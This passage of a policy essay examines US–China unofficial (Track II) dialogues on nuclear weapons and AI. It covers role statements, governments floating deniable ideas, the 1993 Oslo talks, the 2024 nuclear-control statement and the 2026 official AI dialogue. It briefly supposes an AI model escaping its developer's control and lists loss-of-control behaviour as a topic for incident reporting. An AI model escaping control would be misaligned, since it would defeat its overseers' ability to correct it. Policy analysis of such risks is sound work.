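The older nuclear talks show how a role statement can be accurate but incomplete. The chairs opened each meeting by saying that everyone was there in a private capacity, and serving American officials repeated this before they spoke. But Santoro and Gromoll report that organisers had consulted the State and Defense Departments beforehand about timing, substance and "US messaging priorities". The statements were still accurate, because a private person can choose to pass on an official concern, but a Chinese participant would have been wrong to infer from them that Washington had no influence on the conversation.

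Some participants can't or won't fully state their role. A Chinese scholar may not want to tell foreigners that the foreign ministry asked for a report, and an American consultant may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The chair can let them give only their current and past posts. Role statements can clear up honest confusion, but they don't prevent participants from hiding that they came under instruction.

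### Asking whose view it is

A listener can also follow up on a remark by asking, "Who in Beijing would disagree with you?" This lets the speaker describe a debate without claiming to settle it. It is easier to answer, and often more useful, than "Is that your government's position?", which is usually a bad question because a cautious participant has to either say no or recite the position.

Once they knew the Americans well, Chinese participants in the nuclear talks sometimes mentioned that a subject was under review. Some said only that "research was being done", while others described arguments and decisions at the highest level. The amount of detail they gave was a clue to how close they were to the decision.

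The questions participants ask can be just as revealing. The Chinese government turned down an official American briefing on THAAD, a missile defence system that the United States was sending to South Korea. When Chinese participants heard a briefing at the unofficial talks instead, they asked how quickly operators could turn the system's radar towards China and how many batteries South Korea would need. Santoro and Gromoll took these questions as a sign that the Chinese had already studied the system in depth. The questions were also a sign that the subject mattered to people outside the talks.

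It is best to ask a speaker in private whether an idea has official backing. In the session, the speaker may lose face by admitting that the idea is only personal, or get into trouble by hinting that it has official backing.

### Checking through official channels

The surest way to find out whether a government holds a view is to ask the government. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official who contributed to Roberts' collection, suggests exploring a subject in Track 1.5 talks and then passing the results to official talks, which can put an "official stamp" on any assurances. In the Shanghai case, this would have meant asking Chinese diplomats directly what China would do if it were losing a war over Taiwan. They might well have given the same evasive answer, but it would have come from the Chinese government.

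Anyone who asks a government about a scholar's suggestion should not name the scholar. An American negotiator can ask, "Would China consider letting foreign experts check its laboratories' tests?" without adding that a professor in Singapore suggested it would. If the negotiator names the professor, Chinese officials may feel obliged to deny the idea and then ask the professor for an explanation.

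A denial doesn't prove that the idea was only personal. Officials may not be ready to acknowledge it, or those answering may not know that another ministry suggested it. Publicity makes an informative answer even less likely. Once reporters asked about Shanghai at a press conference, Lin had little reason to say anything of substance.

When no official talks are taking place, other unofficial meetings can serve as a partial check. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes one in its summary *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). In October 2024, three months after China put off the official talks, former American and Asian officials met current and former Chinese officials in Beijing to discuss safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. NTI reported that another delegation of former senior US officials went to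 Beijing for talks on the same subject in November 2026. The subject was different from the one in Shanghai, but an American could test an idea from one meeting by raising it at the next with different people.

For now, AI organisers are better placed than the nuclear experts were in 2024, because since September 2026 the two governments have had an official AI dialogue in which to ask such questions. That dialogue could close as quickly as the nuclear one did, so it makes sense to do any worthwhile checking soon.

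### The case for leaving some of it unclear

If a chair required speakers to label every remark as personal, institutional or official, listeners would know better whose view they were hearing, but participants would say less. In 2008 Chinese participants in the nuclear talks argued in front of the Americans about China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans learned that senior leaders had reviewed whether to keep the promise, drop it or attach conditions. Some Chinese participants doubted that it would hold if conventional strikes were destroying China's nuclear forces, and some asked whether it applied to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. They probably would not have said any of this if they had first had to state on whose authority they spoke.

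Vagueness about whether an idea is official also protects participants. At a 2020 workshop, veterans of the nuclear talks from both countries said that taking part carried professional and sometimes personal risks. A scholar who has never said whether an idea was official can more easily drop it when the politics change. The scholar's government can too, which is why governments rarely object to the arrangement.

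Familiarity can partly replace labels. Santoro and Gromoll say that it took participants three to five years to trust each other enough to go beyond their prepared points. After a decade of meeting mostly the same people, the Americans found it easier to notice when the Chinese were unusually confident, angry or quiet, which a newcomer would miss. Few AI dialogues have run that long. According to Brookings, R. David Edelman has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks for seven years, so he can probably judge a Chinese colleague's remark better from familiarity than from any formula.

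But vagueness about whom participants speak for causes problems for people who don't benefit from it. Chinese participants in the nuclear talks eventually argued that official discussions were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Americans objected strongly, since nobody in the unofficial talks could commit China to anything. After fifteen years of talks and about $5 million of Pentagon money, Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, asked whether the meetings had brought official talks any closer, or whether the participants had connections to decision-makers but no power to shape their thinking. He thought the question almost certainly unanswerable.

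A sensible compromise is for participants to say where they work, whom they advise and whether officials briefed them, and then be free to think aloud without labelling each remark. Assurances about what a government would do in an emergency need stricter treatment. If a Chinese professor says that Beijing would warn Washington about a model that had escaped its developer's control, the American participants should record this as one person's expectation and have someone ask Beijing. Until Beijing answers, no emergency plan should depend on receiving that warning.

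## How governments use unofficial talks and take over their results

Governments can use unofficial talks to test proposals without openly making them. A US official who wants to know how Beijing would react to a proposal can ask someone to raise it at an unofficial meeting, where listeners cannot be sure that Washington is behind it.

### Floating an idea

Suppose that in early 2026, before the two governments had an official AI dialogue, a White House official wondered whether China would agree to report serious AI accidents within 24 hours. The official could find out in four steps:

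1. The official asks an American who is about to attend a dialogue to suggest the deadline as a personal idea.
2. At the meeting, the American asks what the Chinese participants think of it. They may answer at once, or consult people in Beijing and answer at the next meeting.
3. The American tells the official what they said.
4. If the answer is encouraging, the official proposes the deadline through formal channels. If it isn't, the official drops the idea, and can deny that it was ever American policy if word gets out.

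If China turned down a formal proposal, both governments might have to defend their positions in public, which would make it harder to try again. They can quietly drop an idea that fails at an unofficial meeting.

The choice of messenger matters because the Chinese participants may not consult anyone about an idea that comes from a graduate student, and nobody will believe a denial if it comes from a serving assistant secretary. A retired general with friends at the Pentagon is probably a suitable choice.

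R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, defended deniability on the Brookings podcast, saying that experts can explore where policies might overlap "in a safe way where governments have total deniability in the outcomes". He compared this to a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity he had taken part in, where governments could adopt or ignore the group's conclusions.

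Edelman's argument works best for ideas that participants thought of themselves, because a government can then truthfully say that the ideas weren't its own. "Total deniability" is too strong, because if an official planted the idea, the denial is misleading, and the person who raised the idea may look foolish or dishonest. If a government often plants ideas and then denies them, people will also stop believing even its true denials.

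Requests can work in the same way as proposals. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic's powerful and restricted model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The paper does not suggest that Beijing was behind the request, but if it was, Beijing learned the answer without having to ask an American company for help itself.

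### Restoring military contacts after August 2022

China cut off several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China-US Focus lists talks between regional commanders, talks between defence policy officials and meetings on safety at sea. Defence attachés kept up routine contact. By the summer of 2023, dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft had made restoring the channels a top priority for the Biden administration. But after meetings in Beijing, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said China had not agreed to restore them (CNA, 2023).

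Sarah Beran was then the top China official on the National Security Council. She told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how military contacts could resume, including at what level and on which topics. Then, she said, "we took it back into the formal channels" and negotiated.

The choice of level and topics mattered because the cancelled channels involved different people and dealt with different problems. For example, Beijing might have been willing to let policy officials meet but not commanders, and an unofficial meeting was a low-risk way to find out.

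Governments can also ask participants to find something out without proposing anything. In early November 2023, half a dozen retired American officers met retired Chinese officers of similar rank in Beijing. The Americans included Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe, and Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. President Biden was due to meet Xi Jinping a week later, and Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to probe how ready China seemed, according to The Wire China (2024). The officials were presumably asking about the military channels. This is the "instructing participants" level of official involvement.

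At their summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. Defence policy officials met at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024 (Kuramitsu, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, 2024). The talks on safety at sea and in the air resumed in Hawaii that April (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume*, 2024).

Beran didn't name the dialogues or say what the Chinese participants answered and whether their answers changed what Washington proposed. The governments were also still talking directly. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, visited the Pentagon in July 2023 to see Ely Ratner, its top official for Asia. Xi may have agreed mainly because he wanted a successful summit. So there is good evidence that the US government used unofficial talks to prepare a negotiation, but not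 that the negotiation would have failed without them.

### Why an official's testimony counts for more

Participants often see an idea discussed at a meeting and a similar policy announced a year later. They usually don't know what else the official was considering in between, or whether anyone read their memorandum. Beran knew which ideas her office had suggested and what American negotiators did next.

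Participants would also like to believe that the talks were worthwhile. Officials have more reason to take the credit themselves, so it is more convincing when one of them admits relying on outsiders.

Beran's testimony still calls for slight caution because, when she spoke to NPR in September 2026, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues. But she was describing what her own office had done, and former colleagues or government records could contradict her. Officials are less reliable on where an idea came from, because an aide may pass on one from an unofficial dialogue without mentioning its source.

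Unofficial work on crises between the two armed forces had much less visible effect. Military and civilian experts had spent years looking for ways to keep a crisis from escalating, through detailed dialogues and simulations. Yet in July 2023 the official arrangements still consisted mainly of communication links and non-binding guidelines, according to the Quincy Institute (2023). US officials also complained that China often failed to answer the military hotline, Republic World reported.

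One likely reason for the difference is that Beran's office had chosen the question and wanted an answer, while the people running the simulations had to find an official interested in theirs.

### Oslo, 1993

In Beran's case, unofficial talks helped restart official ones. In Norway in 1993, unofficial talks between Israelis and Palestinians became official negotiations partway through.

Two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) near Oslo in January. Terje Rød-Larsen, who directed the Norwegian research institute Fafo, hosted them with the help of Norway's foreign ministry. Israeli law had banned such contacts until that month. Several participants later published memoirs, including Yossi Beilin's *Touching Peace*, Uri Savir's *The Process* and Ahmed Qurei's *From Oslo to Jerusalem*. Together they give this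 outline of the Israeli side:

| 1993 | Israelis in the room | Who knew in the Israeli government |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hirschfeld and Pundak | Beilin, the deputy foreign minister |
| February to April | Hirschfeld and Pundak | Also Shimon Peres, the foreign minister, and Yitzhak Rabin, the prime minister |
| May | Savir, director-general of the foreign ministry, joins | A very small circle around Peres and Rabin |
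| June to August | Joel Singer, a former military lawyer, joins | The same circle, until the cabinet voted on the agreement at the end of August |

For the first four months, Rabin could have dismissed the meetings as a private trip by two professors. The PLO would have found it much harder to deny involvement, because Qurei, who led its delegation, was a senior official who reported to its leadership from the start.

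This imbalance was the first drawback of deniability, and it mostly affected the Palestinians. They were negotiating a draft agreement with people who could not commit Israel to anything. Qurei therefore pressed for Israeli officials to join, and Savir's arrival in May finally showed that the government was serious.

The second drawback emerged when Singer read the draft and found it badly flawed. He asked the Palestinians a long list of questions. Israel then reopened points the Palestinians had thought were settled, and the talks nearly broke down in July. If a lawyer had joined earlier, the text might have been better, but Rabin would have found it harder to disown.

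Secrecy also kept out people who knew the subject. While official delegations negotiated in Washington, most of their members did not know that the real bargaining was happening in Norway. When Hanan Ashrawi, the Palestinian delegation's spokeswoman, saw the agreement, she complained that the people who had initialled it had clearly not lived under occupation.

The secrecy that protected the governments in 1993 has made it harder for historians to check the memoirs and establish who persuaded whom. The Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage reported in *Postscript to Oslo* (2008) that files on the secret talks were missing from the foreign ministry's archives for the whole period from January to September 1993. Waage also argues that Norway had little power of its own and worked largely on Israel's terms, a less flattering view of the hosts than their own.

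American and Chinese officials have less need for a secret channel of this kind because they can legally talk to each other. But AI talks have the same timing problem. If officials join only after private experts have agreed on a text, the officials are likely to reopen it, and the other side may see this as bad faith.

### Where the November 2024 nuclear statement came from

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told NPR that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

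The Brookings–Tsinghua talks give him some support. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published in the spring of 2024, reported that the two teams had already reached the same understanding. In their version, humans must also be responsible for the final decision. The teams cannot have copied this from the presidents, whose statement came at least half a year later.

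But the order of events doesn't prove causation. MacCarthy and Schonander, also writing for Brookings, think that each government already considered the policy sensible for its own reasons and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The American record supports them. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* had committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make similar commitments.

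Washington therefore didn't need Track II to supply the idea. Unofficial talks could still have helped in other ways:

- Chinese experts could have shown Washington that Beijing might accept such a sentence.
- The experts could have found wording that avoided other disputes, such as how many nuclear weapons China should have.
- Chinese participants could have assured officials at home that the American proposal wasn't a trap.

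The last of these would probably have mattered most, because the United States had already stated its position and was waiting for China. It is also the hardest to check from outside.

The agreement may have had other causes. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI face to face in May 2024. Biden was about to leave office and probably wanted something to announce, and Xi could agree without giving up any weapon or plan that China was known to have. Shanahan's "only possible" is therefore too strong, though the unofficial talks plausibly made agreement easier.

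Documents could settle much of this, especially the drafts that the two governments exchanged before the summit and any notes on who suggested each change. Shanahan's case would be much stronger if a memorandum reporting the experts' understanding reached the National Security Council before Washington first proposed the sentence, and the staff used it to judge what China would accept. A Chinese ministry paper that cited the dialogue as a reason to agree would be even better evidence. His case would be weak if the American draft simply copied the 2022 review and Beijing accepted it in the last week to help the summit go smoothly.

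So far, Shanahan's claim rests on a participant's account. The public can begin to request Biden's presidential records in January 2030, though classified papers may remain closed for much longer, and the Chinese papers may never come out. Interviewing the officials who drafted the statement would be quicker.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed by early 2024 that weapons using AI should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and someone will probably credit them with this agreement as well. But many governments and campaigners had been asking for human control of such weapons for years, so the similarity is weak evidence that the teams influenced the agreement.

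### What went wrong in Geneva in May 2024

The governments' first official meeting on AI, six months before the nuclear statement, went poorly, which casts doubt on the idea that unofficial talks had prepared them well for the statement. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said each side arrived with its own expectations about the agenda and what the meeting would achieve.

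Other accounts agree. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a mismatch, which they blame for the discussion drifting into politics and trade.

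The White House, however, listed four Chinese bodies with responsibilities for technology or the economy: the ministries of science and of industry and information technology, the Cyberspace Administration and the state planning agency. It also listed the foreign ministry and the party's foreign affairs office. The first four may have sent people from their international departments who knew little about AI models, but the list doesn't show that only diplomats came. The White House described the subject as AI risk and safety, while MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses. Hass, Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander were not in the American delegation, so their accounts of the meeting are probably second-hand.

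Still, hardly anyone defends the meeting as a success, though the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had by then been going on for more than four years. This raises the question of what had failed to reach the officials.

Some of what Americans learned in unofficial talks may not have reached the officials in Geneva. The Americans who went to Thailand that month for talks on military AI had briefed the Pentagon, but the White House's list of the American delegation in Geneva includes only the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Unless Pentagon officials passed on what they heard, the delegation missed some recent, practical advice on talking to Chinese experts about AI.

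Other results came too late. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams knew that the two sides used the same terms differently, and had discussed the first six entries of their glossary in Munich in February. But they did not publish the glossary until August, three months after Geneva.

Shortly before Geneva, Brookings suggested that the governments discuss military AI, threats to critical infrastructure and public safety, and political deepfakes. These were sensible topics for people who already wanted to talk about AI risk, but the list left out export controls, which, according to Singer, the Chinese delegation most wanted to discuss.

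The main problem, however, was probably that American and Chinese officials had not agreed beforehand on whether the meeting would cover the chip controls and what kind of people each side would send. Missing information probably mattered less, since American officials already knew that China disliked the controls. Private experts can warn that the two sides' expectations don't match, but only the governments can resolve the mismatch.

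Unofficial talks may have made the Americans too hopeful. Chinese scientists at the International Dialogue in Beijing that March shared many Western worries about catastrophic risks. An American who had heard about that meeting could easily have expected Chinese officials to want the same conversation. There is no direct evidence that anyone made this mistake. But Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues, wrote in 2026 that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", which suggests that it had been one-sided two years earlier.

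An organiser whose meeting falls just before an official round could therefore ask each delegation what its government would count as a success. If the Americans mention tests for dangerous models and the Chinese mention chips, both governments should learn of the difference before their officials travel.

### Unofficial talks beside the 2026 official dialogue

In September 2026, the governments avoided one of Geneva's problems by sending officials with similar jobs. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York opposite Bessent, who came with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). All three deal mainly with the economy. China Daily mentions no technical experts, though some may have attended. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July that both countries send senior officials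 and experts together.

When the two governments announced the new dialogue a few days later, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But they still used different names for the technology, so the unofficial glossary is still needed.

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the technology news site ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported. A year earlier, participants in an unofficial dialogue that the committee ran had asked for official talks on testing. The speech doesn't show that Bessent got the idea from that dialogue, because Singer, MacCarthy, Schonander and many others had recommended the same thing by then.

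On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. This suggests that the presidents' meeting didn't count as the promised November round.

Now that officials can put questions to each other directly, they have less need to float simple ones. Unofficial talks can do more to prepare the details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out questions for the November round that private experts could work on:

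- What counts as a "major risk", and which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must a government report, how quickly and with what information?
- What happens if a government doesn't report one?

The commentary could itself be a way of floating ideas. Its writer had talked to core participants in US–China Track II talks, a California state senator, a former OpenAI engineer and people connected to China's negotiators. The negotiators' side told the writer that time had been short and that the governments planned to take up specific issues in November. But the commentary doesn't attribute the individual questions to anyone. American readers could not tell whether the last question, about penalties for not reporting, came from a negotiator or a professor. Beijing could also disown it easily because it appeared on a commentary account.

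Unofficial talks can also take up subjects that officials have set aside, such as chips. Chips were not up for discussion in September, and the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on them again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Private experts could at least work out how a dispute over chips might disrupt cooperation on incidents. They would have to be careful, because Singer and others reject any deal that trades chips for safety, and an American who explored such a deal could look as if Washington had sent them.

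MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to avoid bargaining. Each government would share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, without making its own precautions depend on the other's. If the governments follow this advice, their meetings will resemble a Track II workshop. Harder subjects, such as limits on releasing dangerous models, would then suit unofficial talks, where nobody has to defend a national position. Former Biden administration official Chris McGuire wants the governments themselves to discuss constraints on AI development, so it is not settled which subjects belong in official talks and which in unofficial ones.

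Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubts that unofficial talks can do much without government support on both sides. Two days before the September talks, he told NPR that he saw a "vacuum" of leadership. Track II talks "don't fill that vacuum", he said, though they can buy time and prepare new contacts. Samm Sacks, the technology scholar, said in the same report that the best thing the governments could do was signal at a high level that they needed to address AI safety together. Trump and Xi sent roughly that signal a week later.

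Their signal should make it easier to recruit participants and get appointments with officials. It could also lead governments to treat private meetings as rehearsals for their own, and participants may then repeat official positions. But if the official dialogue freezes again, as it did after Geneva, the people who kept meeting unofficially will still know each other.
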